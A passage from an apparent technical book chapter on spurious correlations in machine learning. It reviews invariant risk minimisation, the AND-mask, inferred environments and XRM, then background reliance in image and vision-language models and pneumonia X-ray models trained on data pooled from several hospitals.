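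The effect of merging can be drawn when there are only two environments and two shortcut inputs. In environment A, one class lies on the left and the other on the right, so a vertical line separates them. In environment B, one class lies at the bottom and the other at the top, so a horizontal line separates them. When the environments are merged, a diagonal line separates the classes in both, a rule that training on A or B alone would never have produced. Merging does not create a correlation here, because the classes are balanced in each environment and the between-environment term of the covariance formula is therefore zero.

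Parascandolo and colleagues call this a *patchwork solution* because it joins separate strategies for separate environments. They measure it by changing a trained model's weights in ways that barely change the error in one environment, then checking how far the error in another environment differs. Reversing the diagonal rule's weight on the vertical coordinate has no effect in A but causes the rule to misclassify every example in B. A model that uses the spirals allows fewer such changes, because its predictions in both environments depend on the same weights.

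Ordinary training produces patchwork solutions because it averages gradients. In the two-environment example, A's gradient changes only the horizontal weight and B's changes only the vertical one. The average includes both changes at half strength, so the model learns any pattern that helps in at least one environment. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR. A geometric mean would act more like a logical AND, because it multiplies the gradients together and is zero if any one of them is zero.

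Their practical version is the *AND-mask*. For each weight, it compares the signs of the gradients from the different environments. If enough signs agree, the weight receives the usual average update, and otherwise it does not change. If 16 environments push a weight in random directions, averaging shrinks the typical push only to a quarter of its size, but the chance that all 16 agree is 1 in 32,768.

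On the spiral data, which usually had 32 environments, the AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Pooled training did no better than chance, even with standard measures against overfitting and a search over settings. It learned the spirals only once there were 1,024 environments, far too many for a straight boundary on 32 inputs to fit. This supports Arjovsky and colleagues' concession that pooled training can find a stable rule if it drives the error to zero on enough environments.

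Shahtalebi and colleagues repeated the test with 16 environments. When they chose settings on data from the training environments, test accuracy was 88.0% for the AND-mask, 54.7% for IRM and 45.8% for pooled training. When they chose settings on test data, accuracy rose to 97.3%, 89.0% and 94.2%. So pooled training could learn the spirals with the right settings, which the original search had not found. But nothing in the pooled training data showed which settings would work.

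Parascandolo and colleagues also tried the AND-mask on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no environment labels, by treating each picture as its own environment. When all the labels were replaced with random ones, an ordinary network memorised them, but requiring even slightly more agreement between gradients prevented this. With the correct labels, both networks learned the task and did well on new photographs. When a quarter of the labels were random, the ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, while the masked network tended to predict the correct class for those pictures.

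They conclude that a single dataset can sometimes be enough. If grass appears behind only 80% of cows but every cow picture contains a cow, grass is the less consistent signal even without a second country. This only works when the stable signal is the more consistent one, and they concede that pictures wrongly labelled "cow" could lead the method to discard cow features. In Colored MNIST, where shape mispredicts the label more often than colour does, treating each image as an environment would presumably favour colour.

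### The two hospitals again

Neither experiment includes a signal like the scanner mark, which predicts disease only because hospitals differ in both equipment and patients. The earlier two-hospital numbers show how the AND-mask and IRM would treat it.

Suppose a model starts by predicting the pooled disease rate, 17.5%, for every scan, and the mark is centred so that its pooled average is zero. Hospital A's disease rate is 12.5 percentage points above the pooled rate, and its share of marked scans is 40 points above the pooled share. Its data therefore push the mark's weight up by 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. At Hospital B both differences are negative, so their product is again +0.05. Because the two updates have the same sign, the AND-mask lets them through, even though the mark doesn't predict disease within either hospital.

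This result depends on centring the mark. If the mark is instead coded as 1 or 0, the pushes are +0.1125 and −0.0125, and the AND-mask blocks the update. If the model starts from each hospital's own disease rate, both pushes are zero. Centring features is common practice, so a developer could easily get the bad result without noticing.

The mark fails IRM's condition because 30% of marked scans show disease at Hospital A and only 5% at Hospital B. But a true sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung, can fail it too. Suppose the shadow appears in 80% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Because the disease is much more common at Hospital A, 77% of scans with the shadow show disease there, compared with 30% at Hospital B.

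| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First push on the mark's weight (centred) | +0.05 | +0.05 | AND-mask keeps the mark |
| First push on the sign's weight (centred) | +0.16 | +0.04 | AND-mask keeps the sign |
| Disease rate among marked scans | 30% | 5% | IRM rejects the mark |
| Disease rate among scans with the sign | 77% | 30% | IRM rejects the sign |
| Share of diseased scans with the mark | 90% | 10% | Matching within labels rejects the mark |
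| Share of diseased scans with the sign | 80% | 80% | Matching within labels keeps the sign |

The methods in the last two rows instead require a feature to be equally common among diseased scans at every hospital, and likewise among healthy scans. Arjovsky and colleagues note that such methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. They would fail if the digits themselves changed between environments. Similarly, if Hospital A's patients had more advanced disease and so showed the sign more often, these methods would reject the sign.

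"The same relation to the label" can therefore mean that the feature predicts the label equally well everywhere, or that the label produces the feature equally often everywhere. These meanings agree when the label is equally common in every environment, as in Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues recognise that predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray differs from predicting the label a person would give a photograph, because the disease produces the image. The probability of disease given the image may well change between hospitals in such cases. A simple remedy is to weight the scans so that each hospital has the same disease rate. The sign then satisfies IRM's condition and the mark no longer predicts anything, but the weighting requires the hospital codes.

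The AND-mask also has trouble with grass and colour. In Colored MNIST, both environments at first push the weight on colour up, by 0.6 and 0.8. They begin to push in opposite directions only when the model predicts from colour with about 80% confidence, and by then it has already learned the shortcut. On the benchmark version of Colored MNIST, with settings chosen on test data, Shahtalebi and colleagues report 58.6% for the AND-mask, barely above pooled training and well below IRM.

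### Published failures and replies

Kamath and colleagues found that IRM's penalty can fail in almost the same task that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to demonstrate IRM. They reduced each image to two yes/no inputs, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated what each method would learn from unlimited data. The penalty works as intended with the original percentages, but it fails when shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In a test environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the loss is then 0.18 for IRM with the exact condition, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for IRM with its penalty at full strength. All three still classify by shape, but colour affects the penalised version's confidence the most.

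The penalty does not detect this because it only measures whether scaling all the scores together would reduce the loss. The penalised model is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel when averaged over an environment, so the slope of the loss with respect to the scale is zero. Adding training environments does not help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them.

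In experiments with real networks on this version of Colored MNIST, penalised IRM did about as well as pooled training, although the calculation predicts that it should do clearly worse. A network that processed shape and colour separately came closer to the predicted failure. On the original version, IRM had a much lower test loss than pooled training over a range of settings. But choosing the settings by their results on the training environments would have selected a network that did worse than giving every image the same uninformative prediction.

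One reply is that the penalty is at fault, not the condition, since the exact condition gives the best result in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that a linear check could assign zero penalty to a model that is not invariant. But the strict version is very sensitive to sampling. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in a workable example by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, the only model that still met the strict linear requirement made the same uninformative prediction for every input. A moderate penalty tolerates such differences better, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

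Several models of differing quality can satisfy even the exact condition. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors, one with the same error in every environment and one whose error varies. If the second has lower error in every training environment, IRM selects it, even though its error in the worst possible environment is higher.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a model that nearly matches IRM's ideal solution in training but does no better than pooled training in environments far from the training ones. Their example uses environments with almost no overlap, so the model can in effect memorise which environment each data point comes from. Ahuja and colleagues replied that IRM can improve on pooled training only when the environments overlap significantly.

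In the hospital example, this restriction allows a model to satisfy IRM's condition by learning only to recognise the hospital. If details of a scan reveal exactly where it was made, the model can predict 30% for all scans from Hospital A and 5% for all scans from Hospital B. No summary then occurs at both hospitals, so there is nothing to compare.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents three small linear problems, each with five stable inputs, five spurious ones and, by default, three environments. Three of IRM's four inventors helped write these tests, and IRM mostly fails them. The researchers chose settings using data from the training environments, then shuffled the spurious inputs in the test data so that only a model that ignored them would do well. The "best case" in the table comes from training on data in which the spurious inputs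 were already useless.

| Problem | Pooled training | IRM | AND-mask | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with causes and effects (squared error, first environment) | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Cows and camels (classification error) | 40–47% | 42–50% | 42–49% | 0% |
| Linear version of the spirals (classification error) | 47–48% | 48–49% | 32–36% | 0% |

The environment labels clearly helped in the regression problem, which is similar to the earlier example with X1 and X2. In the cow-and-camel problem, the stable inputs are a hundredth the scale of the background inputs, so a model needs very large weights to use them. This is an extreme case of low availability. The background also agrees with the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, depending on the environment. IRM's penalty depends on errors in the training data, so a model that makes very few errors by using the background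 can have a very small penalty.

More environments helped in some cases. In the linear version of the spirals, IRM and the AND-mask approached the best case once there were about six environments for the five spurious inputs. At that point, the spurious inputs alone could no longer separate the classes in every environment. In the cow-and-camel problem, pooled training still did better than both methods. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models also requires the number of environments to grow with the number of inputs, although two or three were often enough in their experiments.

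Aubin and colleagues also tested versions of the problems in which they mixed the inputs, so that each one combined stable and spurious signals. IRM was largely unaffected, but the AND-mask failed on the mixed version of the spiral problem. This makes sense because the AND-mask checks each weight separately, and after mixing, most weights affect both signals.

Shahtalebi and colleagues found other weaknesses in the AND-mask. When it requires full agreement between many environments, most weights receive no update most of the time. Training then depends heavily on momentum, and the result is sensitive to noise and to the starting weights. Their modified mask also accounts for the sizes of the gradients. It did better than the original on Colored MNIST when they chose settings on test data, but its accuracy on the spirals was only 49.2% when they chose settings on the training environments.

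### Inferring environments from pooled data

If the record of sources is missing, a developer can try to reconstruct useful environments from the pooled examples. The environment inference method of Creager and colleagues starts with a *reference model*, usually a network from ordinary pooled training, and gives every example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) explains that the method adjusts these probabilities to find the split that most violates IRM's condition for the reference model. The developer then trains a new model on the two inferred environments with IRM or a similar method.

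If the reference model for Colored MNIST predicts from colour, the most extreme split puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while shape is right 75% of the time in both because its errors are independent of colour's. Training IRM on this split therefore strongly penalises relying on colour but not relying on shape. Creager and colleagues reached 68.4% test accuracy this way, slightly above the 66.9% that IRM achieved with the real environment labels.

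If the reference model follows shape instead, the procedure separates images by whether their shape agrees with the label. Colour then looks stable, because it agrees with the label 85% of the time in both inferred environments. Creager and colleagues found that the method failed when they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels. At those noise levels, shape was the better predictor and pooled training already worked well. The method assumes that the reference model relies mainly on the spurious signal, and they leave open how to choose such a model in general.

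Developers often stop training the reference model early, before it has learned much about the minority examples. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that choosing when to stop usually requires validation data with human-made group labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. For earlier methods, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs was 79% with the best stopping point and 68% without early stopping.

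Their alternative, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network also predicts labels for the other half. If it confidently contradicts a label there, XRM will probably replace that label with the prediction and use the new label in later training steps. With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. This makes each network increasingly reliant on whatever the other has already learned, which is assumed to be the spurious signal. After training, the examples that either network gets wrong form one environment and the rest form the other.

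XRM chooses its settings by counting changed labels, so it needs no human annotations. Pezeshki and colleagues used the inferred environments to train models with Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group method, and tested them on seven datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 77.3% with the inferred environments, 70.8% with human-made environment labels, and 62.5% with only class labels.

XRM's advantage over human labels comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where XRM scored 69.5% and human labels 10.2%. On the other six datasets, human labels averaged 80.9% and XRM 78.6%. The 10.2% is expected because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both of the original environments, and training for the worst environment keeps such a signal, as it kept X2 in the earlier regression example. Environment labels therefore also need a training method that compares the relation between colour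 and label across environments. XRM's inferred environments are closer to majority and minority groups, which suit worst-group training much better.

Le and colleagues trained a network on pooled data in the ordinary way, then sorted the Colored MNIST training images into eight clusters by the similarity of the network's internal activity. The clusters matched colour almost perfectly (99.99%) but matched the label only about 85% of the time, as expected if they reflected colour alone. Within each cluster, the images with the less common label are likely to be those whose colour is misleading. Le and colleagues made one environment from all of these images, and another from the same images plus an equal number with the more common label.

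IRM reached 68.0% on these two environments. Ordinary training on the balanced set alone reached 65.7%, so most of the improvement over pooled training came from finding and balancing the misleading images. IRM mainly helped further by keeping accuracy steadier when the correlation in the test data changed. Le and colleagues say their method does not restrict the reference model, unlike environment inference. But it assumes that the model's internal activity reflects the spurious feature more than the true one. They showed this only for Colored MNIST and leave more realistic data to future work.

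*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes HRM, which alternates between clustering the examples into environments and learning what is stable across them. HRM too can only work if the clusters reflect differences in the spurious signal.

Pezeshki and colleagues show where such assumptions matter with four versions of Colored MNIST, which differ in whether colour or shape is the stable signal and in which of the two predicts the label better. Pooled training did well when the stable signal was colour, which is easier to learn, and XRM did well when it was shape. But each version with colour stable has the same pooled data as a version with shape stable, so a developer with only the pooled images could not tell which method to use.

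The outside information that Lin and colleagues recommend, such as observation times, can replace this guess, but only in a method designed to use it. When they also gave this information to environment inference and HRM, test performance did not improve and sometimes got worse.

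## Photographs: how much models rely on backgrounds

Researchers know that colour is the spurious signal in Colored MNIST because they added it themselves. With real photographs, they have mostly tested for reliance on backgrounds by running models on pictures from new places, or by cutting objects out and pasting them onto other backgrounds.

### Three pictures of cows

Researchers often credit Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) with carrying out the cow-and-camel thought experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, but they reported no such experiment. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), for instance, write in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that Beery and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell camels from cows and that it failed on cows at the beach. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) cites Beery and colleagues for a similar description.

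"Recognition in Terra Incognita" shows three photographs of cows, each with the top five labels from ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. The other two photographs were taken at the seaside. The labels for one were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels for the other included "mammal" but not "cow".

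This is weak evidence that a model had learned to use grass as a sign of a cow. There were only three pictures, and the researchers had no control over the service's training data. "Beach" is also a correct label for a picture of a beach, and "cow" could have been sixth on the list. The paper's main experiment, on wild animals, is much more informative.

### Familiar and new camera sites

Biologists photograph wild animals with *camera traps*, which are cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from nine new sites. The table shows how often the network misclassified the animal.

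| | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new sites, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping roughly halved the errors at both kinds of site, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice that at familiar ones. Scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though a cropped picture still contains some background. New sites can also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

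Quadrupling the number of training pictures per site raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap.

This study is closer to the problem of pooled data than the cow example. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes and, within one site, gives a model little information about which animal is present. Darkness is an exception, since some animals are active mainly at night. But each site has its own mix of species. If coyotes are common at one site and rare at the others, merging the pictures makes that site's hillside a predictor of coyotes. Like the photo agency's logo, the hillside correlates with the label only between environments.

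Beery and colleagues did not measure how much of the error came from the network associating backgrounds with particular species. The network may instead have had trouble with unfamiliar scenery. Training it on a set in which every site had the same mix of species would be one way to find out.

At new sites, their models lost less accuracy in finding animals than in naming them. On a standard measure of detection, the models scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones. When the models could use the most confident result from several consecutive frames, both scores were about 85%. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a small number of labelled pictures from the new region. They added that new regions often contain unfamiliar species, which also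 lowers accuracy. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

### Swapping backgrounds

A new camera site changes many things at once. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tried to change only the background. They grouped pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures.

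The table shows the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, one trained on the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Test picture | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
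| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The second row is a control, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can lower accuracy even when the new background suits the object. The effect of an unsuitable background is therefore the difference between the second and third rows, 14.3 points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Across all the networks in the study, this difference was 13–22 points for those trained on nine classes and 6–14 for those trained on all of ImageNet.

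Training on all of ImageNet made networks less dependent on backgrounds, but the researchers couldn't explain why. One possibility was that ImageNet has many narrow classes, and telling breeds of dog apart requires attention to the dog. But training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the difference by only 2.3 points. Using more pictures of the same classes had almost no effect.

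Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified about 40–50% of ordinary pictures correctly. They may have used the size of the gap left by the object as well as the scenery. A network trained only on cut-out objects classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the size of the gap.

They also looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, because they could choose from many backgrounds for each object. The most misleading insect background made the network label 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds were much less effective.

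Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally did better on all of these tests. They classified background-only pictures better, but their accuracy also fell less when the background was unsuitable. Among networks trained on all of ImageNet, it fell by 13.6 points for the least accurate network and 7.8 points for the most accurate.

Newer models still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds, some closely related to the object and some not. They measured how closely related two classes were by how similarly ten trained classifiers represented them. Every model, including CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions, became less accurate as the background became less related to the object. Accuracy was 9–19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest.

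Although accuracy declined with distance overall, it rose for a minority of backgrounds, more often human-related scenes than natural ones. The curves also looked different when the researchers measured distance by the meanings of words instead.

When researchers removed the object from each photograph, six representative models still chose the correct class, out of about 1,000, 13.3% of the time on average. However, the researchers filled the gap using software that generates plausible scenery, which could leave clues about what had been there. Xiao and colleagues avoided such software because it might, for instance, learn to put an insect in a gap on a flower.

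### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues cut and pasted images to create training data as well as test data. For their dataset, now known as Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would be right 95% of the time on the training data, but wrong for every bird in the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

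Pooled training did better than that, with 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. But the network had classified nearly every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its poor accuracy on new ones fits the theoretical account of memorisation. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%.

In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on land and half on water. The researchers calculated average accuracy by weighting the groups by their size in the training set, so the 97.3% is the accuracy for a mixture where 95% of the birds match their background.

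Pasting lets the researchers control the background. In natural photographs, a duck on land may be standing instead of swimming, or partly hidden by grass, so a model might misclassify it for reasons other than the background. The researchers assigned the test backgrounds independently of the bird's appearance, so a difference in accuracy between ducks on land and ducks on water must come from the background or from how the bird and background fit together.

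Because the Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, they can't show how often a model will fail on natural photographs, where ducks on land look different from ducks on water. The researchers also chose the 95% figure, so the results show how a network responds to a correlation of that strength, not how common such correlations are. Waterbirds has groups but no environments, so it can't show what developers lose when they merge sources.

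### Improving the worst group without labels

Training methods can raise worst-group accuracy considerably when given each picture's group. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) tries to find the minority pictures without this information. After ordinary training, the method blurs every training picture and checks whether the network's prediction changes. Predictions for minority pictures should change more easily, because the network has memorised those pictures.

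The prediction changed for about 70% of the minority pictures, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority is so much larger, only 169 of the 462 pictures that the method flagged were from the minority. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and trained a new network that saw these four sets equally often. The table compares this with ordinary training and with the same balancing based on the true groups. The last row is calculated from Kumar's group results, weighted by training-set size.

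| Test accuracy | Training pictures | Ordinary training | Balanced by blur test | Balanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Average on the test set | – | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Average on the training mixture | – | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

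The blur test closed most of the gap for waterbirds on land, but only about a quarter of it for landbirds on water. Kumar describes the work as a single observation, with one dataset, one training run per method and one strength of blur. The work also doesn't compare the method with earlier ones under the same conditions. Puli and colleagues tested a penalty on large scores that reached 78.7% on the worst group without using group labels for tuning, so Kumar's 80.8% may not be much of an advance.

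The last two rows show how much average accuracy depends on the mixture. The ordinary network has the highest average of the three on the training mixture and the lowest on the test set, so choosing a network by its average accuracy on held-out training data would favour the ordinary one.

Choosing by worst-group accuracy instead requires enough minority pictures to measure it. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their validation set (the pictures used for choosing settings) and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier without this. If the validation set had been as skewed as the training set, it would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land. One picture would then change accuracy on that group by about 7 percentage points, and chance could easily reverse the ranking of two methods.

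In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several correction methods on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, which also held in the validation data. They conclude that validation scores were an unreliable way to choose models and settings because there were too few minority examples. Most of the methods also needed group labels, and an automatic tool for finding the groups had trouble with complex features and severe imbalance.

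The most consistent method in the study edits each picture until the model changes its answer. A person, or a model known to be unbiased, then checks whether the edit changed the object itself or only something irrelevant, such as a watermark. Pictures with irrelevant edits go back into the training set with their original label. The method doesn't need group labels, but the checker has to supply similar information.

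### Vision-language models

Many current models learn from pictures and text together, in very large collections from the web. Nobody can list all the correlations in such data, and a developer may use the model without further training on the task.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models similar to CLIP, which classify a picture by choosing the short description that matches it best. One test, UrbanCars, uses pictures of city and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to another object such as a traffic light or a cow. There are eight combinations of car, background and object, and models are usually least accurate on one where the background, the object or both suggest the wrong type of car.

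Larger models were generally more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures (rank correlation 0.68), but size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41. The choice of data also seemed to matter. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers attribute the difference to filtering, but the models may also have differed in other ways. In a smaller comparison of models with the same design, those trained on larger and filtered collections also tended to do better.

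Worst-group accuracy can be low here for reasons other than reliance on backgrounds. A model would also score low if it couldn't tell a sedan from a pickup, or if it called nearly every car a city car. These results therefore show that larger models are not reliably better on the worst group, but they don't establish exactly why.

#### Collecting real mistakes

UrbanCars tests correlations that researchers chose in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started with mistakes a model had already made. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice picture questions from existing tests, and it answered 11,225 incorrectly. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the errors that were probably due to spurious correlations. It picked out 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. An umbrella, for example, might lead a model to answer that it is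 raining when the sun is clearly shining.

For each of the 194 cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. The SpuriVerse benchmark consists of the 124 remaining cases and their generated pictures with the feature. The table shows results for some of the 15 models they tested.

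| Model | Original 124 pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original pictures, and the best score was 37.9%. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness because the researchers chose the pictures from GPT-4o's mistakes. That made a low score for GPT-4o inevitable, and other models are likely to share many of its errors. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but the selection affected them too. With only ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point difference is three pictures, so some cases could have passed by chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so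 their scores are weak evidence about the newest ones.

Warning the models about spurious features helped more than asking them to reason step by step. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the picture might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them first, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, compared with 25.0% for step-by-step reasoning.

They also trained two smaller models on some of the cases and tested them on others. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Llama 3.2 and the second is for Qwen 2.5.

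| Additional training | Unseen SpuriVerse cases | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6%, 35.2% | 73.4%, 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8%, 34.4% | 71.2%, 79.8% |
| Original pictures from other cases | 59.2%, 45.6% | 66.5%, 81.4% |
| Generated pictures from other cases | 80.0%, 78.4% | 56.8%, 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2%, 64.8% | 64.7%, 74.5% |

Training on some spurious correlations helped the models handle others they had not seen. The researchers suggest that the models learned to ignore distractions in general and use the whole scene. They interpret the lower scores on ordinary questions as a sign that the models normally depend on shortcuts.

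A less favorable explanation is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer. The obvious answer is always wrong in these cases, so avoiding it would raise the score on unseen cases and lower it on ordinary questions, as happened here. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered roughly half of the loss but removed some of the gain. A better test would include the generated pictures without the misleading feature, since a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should do well on those too.

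Such correlations are still hard to find. According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), most methods look for groups of pictures on which a model does badly at a particular task, so they need a task with known answers. *SPELUNKA* proposes a way to find and name a model's unexpected associations without such a task.

### Is context legitimate evidence?

People use backgrounds too. Xiao and colleagues note that context can be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted, and their results suggest that it often helps models. One of their networks classified about 35% of the test pictures correctly with the original background but not with a random one. It classified only 3% correctly with a random background but not with the original, apparently because the original background misled it. The 35% probably overstates how often a background is necessary, because a random background can mislead the network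 as well as fail to help it. But in ordinary photographs, backgrounds evidently help much more often than they hurt.

Removing background cues can lower accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects with random backgrounds and another on the same number of ordinary pictures. The first was more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds (71.5% versus 53.6%) but less accurate on ordinary ones (73.2% versus 86.0%). Some of the loss on ordinary pictures may come from training on pasted pictures and testing on natural ones. Similarly, Bersch and colleagues found that replacing natural backgrounds with plain ones lowered accuracy by 12–16 points.

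Backgrounds can also lower accuracy when objects are in unusual places. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of household objects against unusual backgrounds and at odd angles. *Contemplating real-world object classification* reports that cropping these photographs to the object improved accuracy by about 20–30%. Cropping also makes the object larger, which may explain part of the improvement.

The Waterbirds training set can be used to calculate how much weight a predictor should give the background. It has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds, so the odds that a bird on land is a landbird are about 62 to 1. The best possible predictor for this mixture would therefore answer "waterbird" for a bird on land only if the bird's own appearance favoured that answer by more than 62 to 1. If the bird were hard to see, the predictor would be right to rely on the background.

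If waterbirds were as likely as landbirds to appear on land, the background would give no information about the bird. The threshold would fall to about 3.3 to 1, reflecting only the larger number of landbirds. A predictor that kept the threshold of 62 to 1 would then misclassify many waterbirds on land that it could have recognised.

As with the scanner mark, using the background is therefore reasonable while the mixture stays the same, and part of the shortfall in worst-group accuracy would remain even with the best possible predictor. In Kumar's results, ordinary training did 1.7 points better on the training mixture than balancing by true groups, but 6.5 points worse on the test set.

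Models don't always make good use of context. In a study of one image model, Bersch and colleagues found pictures that the model got wrong even though many parts of the image pointed to the correct object. The model had the evidence it needed but failed to combine it properly. Re-ranking its answers using those parts of the image improved accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method.

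Relying on context is also easier to defend for some backgrounds than for others. Ducks spend time on water in most countries and in most photographers' pictures, so water is reasonable evidence for a duck almost anywhere. A particular hillside, however, is evidence for coyotes only at the camera site where it appears. A person who knew that the pictures came from different cameras would not expect the hillside to be useful at a new site, but a model trained on the pooled pictures has no comparable basis for treating it differently from the water.

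## Hospital data: correlations created by combining sources

Hospital data provide better evidence than camera-trap data on whether models learn to associate a source with a label, because researchers have varied how much disease rates differ between hospitals.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of scans labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in Indiana.

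Part of this gap reflects differences between the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's scans came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Labelling practices also differed. At Mount Sinai, software labelled scans from radiologists' reports and counted a scan as pneumonia even if the radiologist mentioned the disease only as a possibility.

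The researchers trained one network on each of the two larger collections and one on both together. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last row of the table is for a rule that ignores the image and scores each scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate.

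| Trained on | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Merged test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
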